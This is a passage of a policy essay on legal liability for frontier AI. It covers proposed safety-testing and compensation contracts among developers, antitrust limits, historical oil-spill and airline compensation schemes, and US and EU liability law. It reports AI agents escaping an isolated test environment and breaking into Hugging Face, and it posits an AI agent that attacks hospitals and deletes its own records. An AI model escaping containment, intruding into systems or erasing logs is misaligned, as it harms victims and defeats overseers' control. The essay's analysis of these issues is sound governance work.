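By the time the first Accord expired in May 2018, it reported that factories had fixed more than 80% of the hazards found in the initial inspections. Only a small part of this was directly due to arbitration. A rival scheme that Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up in 2013 gave unions no power to enforce the companies' promises, yet it reported a repair rate above 90% when it closed at the end of 2018. Inspections and the fear of losing orders may explain most of the repairs in both schemes. But arbitration clearly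 did give the unions a remedy against two brands that they believed were not keeping their promises.

### A safety contract between frontier developers

Frontier developers could combine the Accord's inspections with the Bermuda Form's firmer arbitration clause. In outline, such a contract might read as follows.

1. *Duty.* Before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company, each developer completes agreed tests for dangerous capabilities and meets agreed security standards. If its model fails, the developer stops work on that model until it has fixed the problem.
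2. *Inspection.* An independent body appoints evaluators, who have continuing access to each developer's staff, models and training records. The body publishes a summary of their findings.
3. *Remedies.* Each developer deposits $500 million with a bank in a neutral country. The inspection body can halt work on a model for 30 days. A tribunal can extend the halt, order tests or repairs, and award fixed sums from the deposit.
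4. *Who may sue.* Any signatory may bring a claim, and so may the inspection body and a few organisations that sign on the public's behalf, such as hospital associations.
5. *Disputes.* English law governs, and the seat is London. An emergency arbitrator can act within two weeks, and a full tribunal must decide within six months.

The fixed sums are needed because ordinary damages would be close to nothing. If a developer skips a test and no disaster follows, its rivals would struggle to prove a loss. English courts enforce an agreed sum unless it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance, a test the UK Supreme Court set in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015). Developers could argue that each has a large interest in preventing the others from causing a catastrophe, but no court has considered that argument.

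One part of the outline already exists in voluntary form. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a three-step plan: embedded evaluators at each developer, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and they had started work by November (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). But a company can usually drop a policy it has only announced, while under the contract it would owe the other signatories money for doing so.

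Six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories called the accord morally binding. A signatory that skipped its audits would face criticism, but the other signatories could not take it to a tribunal.

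It is harder for an AI company to promise to slow down than to promise to test its models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's S-1, which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, as treating slowing down as something the whole industry must do together, apart from the evaluators. Anthropic has since taken a small step alone, announcing in November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It still has an obvious commercial reason not to go much further while its rivals continue.

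A contract could take effect only when, say, four named developers have signed, so that none of them would have to slow down first. Each would then be bound as firmly as by any other commercial agreement. The contract could not bind a rival that refused to sign or a company founded later, so the signatories would also need a clause ending the slowdown if an outsider caught up with them. An agreement in which each developer slows down because the others do is also the kind most likely to break competition law.

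### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements under the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering justifications. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a formal pause could fall into this group because the developers would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement existed.

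Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but a company could not rely on that.

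On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California for triple damages, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and OpenAI's reply as acceptance, and they cite Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. If companies signed a contract, future plaintiffs would not have to prove that an agreement existed, only that it was illegal.

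The antitrust risk depends largely on what the developers promise. Felstead discusses a proposal by the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which, if one model fails a test, other developers must pause work on similar models. The scheme is easier to defend if each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor, but one company's failure still reduces another's output. The outline above avoids this because it stops only the model that failed. It looks more like an industry safety standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. However, it lets rivals continue working on models that may have the same flaw.

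Companies can also use safety standards to hide collusion. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of steel electrical conduit who had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product. Large AI developers could similarly write tests that only they can afford. An independent inspection body, fees that rise with revenue, and a ban on sharing prices or release plans would reduce that danger but not remove it.

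The Trump administration called developers' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. A letter would be useful for the testing contract, but it would not stop consumers from suing. Felstead points out that a statute requiring developers to stop at a given level of capability would largely solve the problem, since developers who obeyed it would not be conspiring.

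Competition law can also defeat the award itself. In *Eco Swiss v Benetton* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Union's competition rules count as public policy when a national court reviews an award. American courts asked to enforce an award can also check that the tribunal took competition law into account. If the slowdown were illegal, a developer that broke its promise could raise that as a defence, first before the tribunal and then against enforcement under article V.

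### Secrecy and delay

Arbitration is usually private. In the Bangladesh cases, the tribunal disclosed that the proceedings existed and published redacted orders, but kept the brands' names secret. Bermuda Form awards are also confidential, and the law firm Covington's *Dealing with an Extra Digit* (2025) lists this among the difficulties for policyholders. Confidentiality could do more harm in AI cases. If a tribunal found that a developer had hidden a failed test, the finding could be kept from the developer's customers and insurers and the widow's lawyers, who would all want to know about it.

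The parties can avoid most of the secrecy of arbitration with a contract that requires the tribunal to publish the developer's name, the breach and the remedy. Some technical details should stay secret, because a full account of how a model helped to design a weapon could help someone do it again. The tribunal would have to decide what to remove, and the developer would press it to remove too much.

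Delay is a more serious problem. The first Bangladesh case took 17 months to reach a settlement, without a hearing on the merits. Felstead cites the evaluator METR's estimate that the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow about nineteenfold over 17 months, and the model in dispute would be obsolete long before the tribunal ruled.

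Emergency arbitrators can make temporary orders within about two weeks. English courts have had express powers to support those orders since August 2025, but it is unsettled whether the New York Convention covers such orders, because they are not final awards. The outline therefore lets the inspection body halt work before any dispute about the halt is decided. Similarly, under British construction contracts, an adjudicator normally decides a dispute within 28 days, and the parties must comply with the decision until a court or tribunal rules otherwise. A halt would still depend on the developer obeying it for the first few weeks, although the deposit would make disobedience expensive.

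### Outsiders and reluctant signatories

The safety contract's fixed payments would not go to the widow. English law would let the parties give future victims enforceable rights under the contract, but developers would probably resist such an open-ended promise. The Accord addressed this by having unions sign and sue. The hospital associations in the outline would do the same, though they might settle for terms that some patients disliked. Victims who want compensation need a separate kind of agreement in which companies promise to pay them.

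It is also unclear why any developer would sign a testing contract. The clothing brands signed in the weeks after more than 1,100 deaths, and Gap still refused because it objected to the legal liability. The Bermuda insurers' founders wanted cover that nobody else would sell them. Developers do cooperate to protect their revenue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies share information about attempts to copy their models. A testing contract, however, would put some of their revenue at risk.

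A developer that already pays for thorough testing might sign the contract so that its rivals have to bear the same cost. Careless developers, whose signatures matter most, would need pressure from their customers or insurers. Large customers could refuse to buy from developers that haven't signed, much as the brands threatened to stop buying from unsafe factories. Insurers could make signing a condition of cover. If neither does so, the most likely signatories are companies that would have done most of the testing anyway.

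## Industry agreements that paid victims where treaties did not

Companies in some industries have agreed by contract to compensate outsiders, which the safety contract between developers would not require. Tanker owners did so first, in 1969, while governments were still negotiating a treaty.

### TOVALOP and CRISTAL

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall with about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil. The slick reached English and French beaches, and Crain's *Troublesome Aspects of the Sedco 135 Disaster* puts the two governments' clean-up costs at more than $16 million. The governments then had trouble finding a court to hear their claims, because the ship's owner was a Bermudian company with no presence in England. Most such companies owned a single ship, but this one happened to own two others. Four months after the wreck, one of them called at Singapore, where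 the British government had it arrested, and the owner agreed to let English courts hear the claims.

Griggs, whose father advised the ship's liability insurers, suggests in *"Torrey Canyon", 45 Years On* that without this luck the claimants might have had no court in which to sue. They would also have had to prove negligence, and English law could have capped the damages at about £1.5 million. Meanwhile, the owner and charterers asked an American court to limit their liability under a law that capped it at the value of what was left of the ship, which was a lifeboat worth $50.

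On 7 January 1969 the industry published the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution, or TOVALOP. *Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement Concerning Liability For Oil Pollution* (1969) lists seven original signatories, all oil companies or their tanker businesses, including BP, Shell and Texaco. Most accounts treat the agreement as a response to the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*. Griggs says talks began before the wreck, after spills off the Cape of Good Hope had led to calls for South Africa to demand proof of insurance from every passing tanker. The companies feared that other coastal states would copy such a law. Griggs heard this from BP's and Shell's tanker lawyers over breakfast in Cape Town in May 1968, more than a year after the wreck, so his account is thin evidence of when the talks began, though much better evidence of what the companies wanted to prevent.

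Under TOVALOP, an agreement among tanker owners, an owner whose ship spilled oil at first promised only to clean it up or to repay a government that did, according to *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977). Private victims such as fishermen gained more from a revision that took effect in June 1978. It copied most of the terms of the Civil Liability Convention, the treaty on tanker spills that governments adopted in November 1969 and that came into force in 1975. *The International Law Regarding Ship-Source Pollution Liability and Compensation* (Marchand, 2017) credits TOVALOP with introducing strict liability in 1969, but the original terms seem to have let an owner avoid payment by proving that it was not at fault. The revised terms came closer to strict liability, with a short list of exceptions such as war.

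The limit was $160 per ton of the ship's tonnage or $16.8 million, whichever was less, according to the textbook *Voyage Charters*. A supplement agreed in 1986 raised the maximum to $70 million for some cargoes. Victims had two years to notify the owner of a claim. The federation that ran the scheme paid no claims itself, but it required owners to prove they had insurance.

Oil companies added a second layer in January 1971 through CRISTAL, a Bermuda company to which they contributed in proportion to the oil they received. Cristal Limited's *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution* set the limits for 1994 to 1997. For a spill from a 50,000-ton tanker, the owner's layer was the first 21.9 million special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, then worth about $1.40 each. If a CRISTAL member owned the cargo, CRISTAL paid further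 claims until the total reached SDR 61.3 million, or roughly $86 million. For the largest tankers, the total was SDR 120 million. If approved claims exceeded the limit, CRISTAL reduced them all in proportion.

About 100 spills could have qualified for compensation from CRISTAL in its first six years, but it rarely had to pay because the victims of most spills got enough from other sources.

Members let both agreements lapse on 20 February 1997. TOVALOP then covered 97% of the world's tanker tonnage (Knott 1997, *Watching the World Hole appears in tanker spill cover*), but 97 countries had joined the treaty and owners saw little reason to keep paying for a parallel scheme. The insurance firm Sedgwick warned that an owner could now "walk away" from a spill in a country that had not joined, leaving the victims to sue a company whose only asset was a wreck. Victims in those countries were in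 much the same position as victims in 1967.

### OPOL

The tanker treaty did not cover offshore wells. As drilling in the North Sea grew, thirteen oil companies signed the Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement, or OPOL, on 4 September 1974. The signatories, listed in *Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement* (1974), include most of the companies behind TOVALOP. OPOL was also meant to be temporary. In 1977 governments agreed a convention on pollution from offshore wells, but they had disagreed over whether to limit operators' liability, and no state ever ratified it. OPOL is still in force. Fajimolu (2025) told Lloyd's insurers in *Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement Endorsement* that its members last amended it in November 2024.

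Under OPOL, each operator accepts strict liability for pollution from its wells and platforms, now up to $250 million per incident. A damaged fishing port claims by writing to the operator with the date, the place and an approximate sum. If the operator fails to pay what it owes, the association that runs the scheme investigates and can call on the other members to pay. OPOL holds no fund for this purpose, as Scott notes, so the other members pay only after an operator defaults.

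That guarantee gives members a reason to check one another's finances. Under the rules of the Offshore Pollution Liability Association (2017), an operator must show in advance that it can pay $250 million for one incident and $500 million in a year, through insurance, a guarantee or its own balance sheet. Leaving is also harder than it was under CRISTAL, whose members could leave after six months. The association's *Offshore Pollution Liability Agreement, 1974, as Amended* (1974) normally lets a company that still runs a well withdraw only if it has just voted against an amendment. The members can end the scheme by a 75% vote, but only with three years' notice.

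Britain makes OPOL membership a condition of an operator's licence. Every active operator in British waters belonged in 2013, according to Marine Link's *OPOL Appoints Charles Taylor for Administration/Financial Services* (2013). Oil & Gas UK's *Oil Pollution Emergency Planning and Reporting* explains that the regulator may also ask for proof of insurance to cover stopping a blowout and cleaning up the worst plausible spill.

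### STOPIA and TOPIA

By 2005 the tanker treaties provided three layers of compensation. The shipowner paid up to a limit that depended on the size of the ship. An international fund, financed by companies that receive oil, then paid up to a higher limit. A new Supplementary Fund, also financed by oil receivers, paid above that limit in countries that had joined it. Oil receivers complained that they were paying too much, particularly for spills from small tankers, and governments were considering revising the treaties.

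Shipowners offered to split the overall cost equally with the oil receivers by contract if governments abandoned the revision. The fund's member states abandoned it in October 2005, and Gard's *No. 9/2005* (2006) reports that many of them relied on this offer. The offer led to two agreements, STOPIA for small tankers and TOPIA for tankers of every size, which took effect on 20 February 2006.

STOPIA raises the minimum liability limit for a small tanker's owner from SDR 4.5 million to SDR 20 million, or from about $6 million to about $27 million at the March 2025 exchange rate given by IOPC Funds (2025). If a small tanker causes $20 million of damage, the owner pays $6 million under the treaty and the international fund pays $14 million. Under STOPIA, the owner then reimburses the fund for the $14 million. The victims get $20 million either way. Under TOPIA, which covers the next layer of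 compensation, the owner repays half of what the Supplementary Fund has paid.

STOPIA was tested early, when the tanker *Solar 1* sank in the Philippines in August 2006 and the owner's insurer reimbursed the international fund for compensation above the treaty limit. The Supplementary Fund had not paid any claims by 2024, so TOPIA remained untested.

Owners rarely decide individually whether to join. Nearly all large tankers have liability cover from a group of mutuals, which are insurers owned by the firms they insure. These mutuals automatically enter their members' tankers in the agreements as a condition of cover. STOPIA had 7,814 ships entered in November 2025, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025). The agreements provide for periodic reviews, and the terms must change if either shipowners or oil receivers have borne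 more than 60% of the total cost since 2006.

### The airline agreements

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 capped what an airline owed for a passenger's death on an international flight at a sum worth about $8,300 in the 1960s. A 1955 protocol doubled the cap for countries that joined it, but the United States still thought the cap far too low. In November 1965 it gave six months' notice that it would leave the convention. Its withdrawal would have exposed airlines to unlimited claims in American courts.

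In May 1966, days before the deadline, the main airlines serving the United States agreed to pay up to $75,000 per passenger, including legal costs, on journeys that began, ended or stopped there. They also gave up the defence that they had taken all necessary measures to avoid the accident, which made them strictly liable up to that sum. The American government withdrew its notice, and its aviation regulator approved the agreement. That approval protected the airlines from the kind of antitrust claims that AI developers now face.

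Article 22 of the convention already let an airline and a passenger agree on a higher limit, so the airlines did not need a treaty amendment. They wrote the new limit into their conditions of carriage, so each passenger was a party to the promise and could sue on it directly.

Inflation reduced the value of $75,000, and limits on most routes outside the United States were never that high. Japanese airlines dropped their limits in 1992. In October 1995 airlines meeting in Kuala Lumpur agreed to waive the limits on compensatory damages, and more than 100 eventually joined. Under the terms most of them adopted, an airline was strictly liable for the first SDR 100,000 of a passenger's loss and could avoid paying the rest only by proving that it had taken all necessary measures. Governments put a very similar two-part rule into the Montreal Convention of 1999, which took effect in 2003 and has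 largely replaced both agreements.

This is probably the best example of a private agreement leading to stricter public law. Its main weakness for present purposes is that it was a promise only to customers, so people on the ground who were harmed by a crash could claim nothing under either agreement.

### The biodiversity Compact

In the late 2000s, governments were negotiating liability rules for genetically modified organisms under the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving such organisms safely between countries. Six of the largest companies in the agricultural biotechnology industry (BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta) drew up their own contract, called the Compact, which took effect in 2010. Members promise to repair damage their organisms do to biodiversity, or to pay for the repair, up to a limit.

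Only states can claim, and they must prove to arbitrators that the damage is measurable and significant and that a member's organism caused it. A farmer whose crop loses value because of stray modified seed gets nothing, since that is not damage to biodiversity. Governments still adopted a supplementary protocol in October 2010, which came into force in 2018. It requires states to provide for the repair of damage to biodiversity but leaves most questions of civil liability to national law.

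No state is known to have brought a claim under the Compact. This may be because no member's organism has done damage of that kind, or because the standard of proof deters states.

### How a non-signatory can claim

Under older English contract law, only the parties to a contract could enforce it, even if they had made it for someone else's benefit. CRISTAL's contract followed this rule. Its members agreed to compensate "any Person" who suffered pollution damage, but another clause limited CRISTAL's obligations to the members. The contract also made CRISTAL the sole judge of whether a claim was valid and ruled out a trust, which might have given victims rights over the money. A fisherman whose claim CRISTAL had wrongly rejected would have had little chance in court and would have had to rely on the members' wish to keep the scheme credible.

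The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 changed this in England. Under section 1, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract says so. An outsider can also enforce a term that is meant to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend it to be enforceable by the outsider. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the outsider need not exist when the parties sign. American law gives similar rights to "intended beneficiaries".

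STOPIA and TOPIA use England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. Neither international fund is a party to the agreements, but each agreement lets the relevant fund sue an owner in the fund's own name in the English High Court. The funds can also claim directly from the owner's insurer, which matters if the owner has no money. The Offshore Pollution Liability Association excluded the 1999 Act from its rules, although claimants keep any rights that exist apart from the Act.

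Several developers could use this device to give the widow a claim by signing a contract under English law with a clause such as: "If a signatory's model causes a person's death, that signatory will pay the person's dependants up to $1 million, whether or not it was at fault, and they may enforce this promise." The clause would cover her even if nobody had heard of her beforehand. She would still have to prove that the model caused the death, but she would not need to find a court willing to apply Kenyan law to a Californian company.

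If the contract required her claim to go to arbitration, section 8 of the Act would treat her as a party to the arbitration agreement. She could then seek to enforce an award in California under the New York Convention. The developer might object that she never signed the agreement, but this looks weak because the developer did sign it and she would be relying on the developer's own promise. However, foreign courts have rarely had to consider this objection.

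How well the promise protected victims would depend on its drafting. Under section 2, signatories may cancel or reduce an outsider's rights until that person has accepted the promise or has relied on it in a way the signatories knew of or should have foreseen. Most victims learn of such a promise only after they have been hurt, so the contract should prohibit changes that affect past accidents, as TOPIA does. The developer can also raise any defence that the contract would give it against another signatory, so a wide exception for misuse by customers could defeat most claims.

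### Why the schemes lasted

All of these schemes began with between six and a few dozen firms. Groups that small can agree on a text quickly, and each member can see whether the others are keeping to it. But TOVALOP had to reach thousands of shipowners. It did so through the standard terms oil companies used to hire tankers, in which the owner warranted that its ship was in the scheme. An owner who stayed out would have lost business from the largest customers in the market.

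Fear of separate national laws was a powerful motive for these agreements. South Africa could have imposed its own terms on passing tankers, and the American notice of withdrawal gave the airlines a deadline to agree. The biotechnology companies and the shipowners of 2005 were responding to treaty negotiations. The threat of new law seems to matter most at the start. Once a scheme is running, members stay for other reasons, such as an insurer's rules or a licence.

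When tanker owners proposed to copy the treaty's terms in the 1970s, their mutual insurers objected that countries that had not joined the treaty would enjoy its benefits without its burdens, according to Bessemer Clark's *The Future of Tovalop*. The insurers also doubted that a contract could make every claimant share a single limited fund, as the treaty could. They eventually approved the revision, and their support was probably indispensable, because a small shipping company could not be relied on to pay the promised $16.8 million by itself.

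Oil damage is also fairly easy to measure. A port has invoices for clean-up work, and a fisherman has records of earlier catches. CRISTAL's contract covered reasonable restoration of natural resources but excluded any other environmental damage, which would have been much harder to price. The tanker is usually easy to identify as well, so disputes tend to be about the amount.

A licensing rule has helped OPOL last more than fifty years without a treaty to replace it, because operators cannot leave the agreement and keep drilling in British waters. The Bangladesh Accord had no such state support, and its signatories were free to let it expire.

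This sample is biased toward successes, though, because industries that discussed an agreement and then dropped it have left few records. These conditions may also have been present in some of the failures.

### Low limits, delayed laws and untested claims

The most serious criticism is that the limits were far too low for the worst accidents. In March 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled about 220,000 tons of oil off Brittany, and France reportedly spent $300 million on the cleanup. TOVALOP and the treaty both had a limit of $16.8 million, less than 6% of that amount. After an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 1979, claims came to nearly $400 million. Crain called the limit unrealistically low and pointed out that the treaty did not cover the drilling rig anyway.

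OPOL's present limit of $250 million is even smaller relative to the cost of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing eleven workers and spilling oil for 87 days. BP later put its total cost at about $65 billion, which is 260 times the limit. That total includes fines, which OPOL would never cover, but BP spent some $14 billion on the response and clean-up alone, and the limit is less than 2% of that. Although OPOL did not apply in the Gulf, its members responded to the disaster by raising the limit from $120 million to $250 million later that year.

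Victims of a similar blowout in British waters could still sue the operator for more under ordinary law, but they would generally have to prove negligence, and whether they recovered anything would depend on the operator's wealth. A small operator would probably have gone bankrupt, but BP could afford to set aside $20 billion for claims within two months of its blowout, and it waived an American statutory limit of $75 million on some damages.

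The limits are high enough for most accidents. Marchand reports that shipowners have met about 95% of oil spill claims without drawing on the international funds. A scheme with a low limit can therefore compensate most victims in ordinary years, but it fails in a catastrophe.

Critics also suspect that voluntary schemes delay stricter laws. STOPIA and TOPIA are the clearest evidence, because governments gave up revising the treaties partly in return for them. The 1966 airline agreement removed an American threat that might have forced governments to raise the limits for everyone, and passengers elsewhere waited decades for higher limits. When TOVALOP ended, Sedgwick reported that many in the industry hoped this would push the remaining countries to ratify the treaty, which implies that TOVALOP had made ratification less urgent.

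Voluntary schemes do not always delay treaties. Governments adopted the Civil Liability Convention only ten months after TOVALOP was published, and they had TOVALOP's text before them at the conference. The airlines' 1995 terms also gave governments a working model. Voluntary schemes seem to slow legislation mainly when industry offers them as a substitute, and to do less harm when everyone expects a treaty to follow. Even then, the treaty may not come, as OPOL's founders discovered.

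It is also hard to judge how well some of the promises would hold, because they have rarely been tested. There is no known case in which OPOL's members had to pay for another member that defaulted. The oil schemes settled most claims privately, which was faster and cheaper for victims but produced few rulings on what the contracts meant. The airline agreements are the main exception, since passengers' families sued under them in ordinary courts for decades.

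### A compensation agreement between frontier developers

There are perhaps ten frontier developers, fewer than signed OPOL, which is few enough to negotiate an agreement. They could each agree to accept strict liability, up to a stated sum, for deaths, injuries and specified losses that their models cause. Since the agreement would not restrict what anyone builds or sells, it should raise fewer problems under competition law than an agreed slowdown would.

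Extending such an agreement to the rest of the AI market would be harder than it was for tankers. Cloud companies and large customers could insist on membership, much as oil companies did when they hired ships. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy, modify and run the model without the developer's involvement, whereas a tanker stays under the control of an identifiable owner and crew. Developers of open models would probably refuse strict liability for whatever strangers did with their models, and an agreement without those developers would leave a large gap in coverage.

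Some governments can put more pressure on developers than others by threatening to pass liability laws. South Africa had leverage because tankers had to pass its coast. Kenya has much less, because a developer that disliked a Kenyan liability law could block Kenyan users and still harm Kenyans through an agent released elsewhere. The European Union and California have more leverage than Kenya. The Union's revised product liability rules apply to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, so developers now have less reason to offer an industry agreement to avoid legislation there. A firm proposal for strict liability in California, with a set date, would be closer to the American ultimatum of 1965.

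The shipowners' mutuals could bring thousands of tankers into STOPIA by changing their own rules. No insurer now has a similar position among AI developers, but that need not prevent an agreement, because OPOL lets an operator rely on its own balance sheet. Google could easily show that it can pay $250 million. A younger developer that is spending investors' money faster than it earns revenue might have to deposit cash or find a guarantor.

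Only some kinds of damage would be practical to measure. After the hospital attack, the hospitals could show what they had paid to restore their networks, and courts routinely value deaths and injuries. But it would be almost impossible to put a figure on a fall in public trust or a slow loss of jobs. The contract would have to list the losses it covered and leave the rest to ordinary law.

Proving which model caused the harm could be harder than adding up the losses. Spilled oil can be traced to a ship, but an AI agent that carries out an attack might call several companies' models and delete its own records. The signatories could require one another to keep logs for a fixed period and open them to an independent investigator after an accident. They could also presume that a model was responsible if its developer had failed to keep the logs. Without some such rule, victims would be unable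 to show that the agreement's enforceable promise of payment applied to them.

The limit would need to be much higher than OPOL's. If the attack cost $3 billion, a promise of $250 million would cover about 8% of it, and a hospital that had lost $10 million would receive roughly $830,000. A second layer modeled on CRISTAL could make the full $3 billion available. Each developer would cover the first $500 million of harm from its own models, and all the signatories would share the next $2.5 billion in proportion to their revenue. A developer with a tenth of the signatories' revenue would owe $250 million if a rival's model caused the harm, so it would want to inspect that rival's safety work before signing, and might decide not to sign.

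A licence condition could overcome that reluctance, but Western governments do not require developers to join a compensation scheme before releasing a model. China already requires companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, and it could make membership a condition of registration. Governments elsewhere could start by buying only from members. This would reach developers that want public contracts, but a licence condition would reach further, as Britain's rule for oil operators suggests.

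## Who would pay for an AI catastrophe, and how that changes a developer's choices

No frontier developer has signed a compensation agreement of that kind, so victims of the hospital attack would have to rely on ordinary liability law. American, Chinese and European law matter most, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and new European rules on defective products take effect this month.

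### Negligence and product liability in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI, so claims depend mostly on state law that judges have developed case by case. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff would have to show that the developer owed the victim a duty of care, was careless, and caused the harm. Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

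If a customer or a hacker had set the agent to work, the developer would argue that this person caused the harm. American courts usually reject that argument when the misuse was foreseeable. Developers discuss cyberattacks at length in their own safety frameworks, so it would be hard for them to claim they hadn't foreseen one.

The hospitals face a different obstacle, the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses near Los Angeles that lost customers after a gas storage field leaked for almost four months and thousands of residents moved out. The rule might also apply to a hospital whose network went down but whose machines still work, though the hospital could argue that deleted records are damaged property.

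Product liability is more generous to claimants in some respects. California's courts have let injured bystanders sue manufacturers since 1969. Since 1978, once a claimant there shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But the claimant must first persuade the court that an AI model is a product rather than a service or a form of speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the point. The state of Florida's suit against OpenAI may produce such a ruling. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit alleges negligence and strict liability, among other claims, and names the company's chief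 executive personally.

Courts also impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, but no court is known to have included AI among them. All of these doctrines protect foreigners as well as Americans. If a California court kept the widow's case and applied California law, she would have the same claim as the widow of a patient in Los Angeles.

### California's reporting law and its suit against OpenAI

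In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which put much more weight on liability than its replacement, SB 53. He signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), in September 2025. The act relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

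The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe this as the most a developer could be fined for a disaster above those thresholds. That description could mislead because, according to the California Legislature's analysis, the penalty applies to a missing document, a false statement or a breach of the developer's own framework. A developer that followed its framework and filed every report could owe nothing under SB 53 even if its AI disabled 400 hospitals. The $1 million maximum also does not limit what victims can claim in tort.

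SB 53 might require a developer to disclose a danger to people in Kenya, but it gives those people no claim because, as PolicyRisk notes, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

California has since sued OpenAI over an actual incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of these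 publicly. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single it out, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine against conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. He wants court orders to end the practices, restitution, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, but they could be much higher if it counted each misled customer separately. A public nuisance claim can cost a company far more than these penalties. In an earlier California case, three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to deal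 with lead paint in homes.

The suit would not compensate someone like the widow, because restitution returns money that a defendant wrongly took and nuisance orders remove a continuing danger. But an order to test agents in properly isolated systems would protect hospitals in Kenya as much as those in California. Evidence from the case could also help later claimants. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Bonta's argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous. A private claimant suing for negligence would want to prove the same thing.

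### The European Union's two directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not cover models that reach the market by 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules apply to such a model until someone substantially modifies it. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, and not all have those laws ready. Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

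Under the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), manufacturers are liable without fault for damage from defective products. Software is a product even if customers use it only through the cloud, and an AI developer counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and warnings alone do not make a defective product safe. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, victims can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union.

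The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court should presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The court should also presume a defect if the developer withholds evidence it had to disclose or broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. A developer remains fully liable even if a hacker exploited the defect. Neither a contract nor national law may cap its liability.

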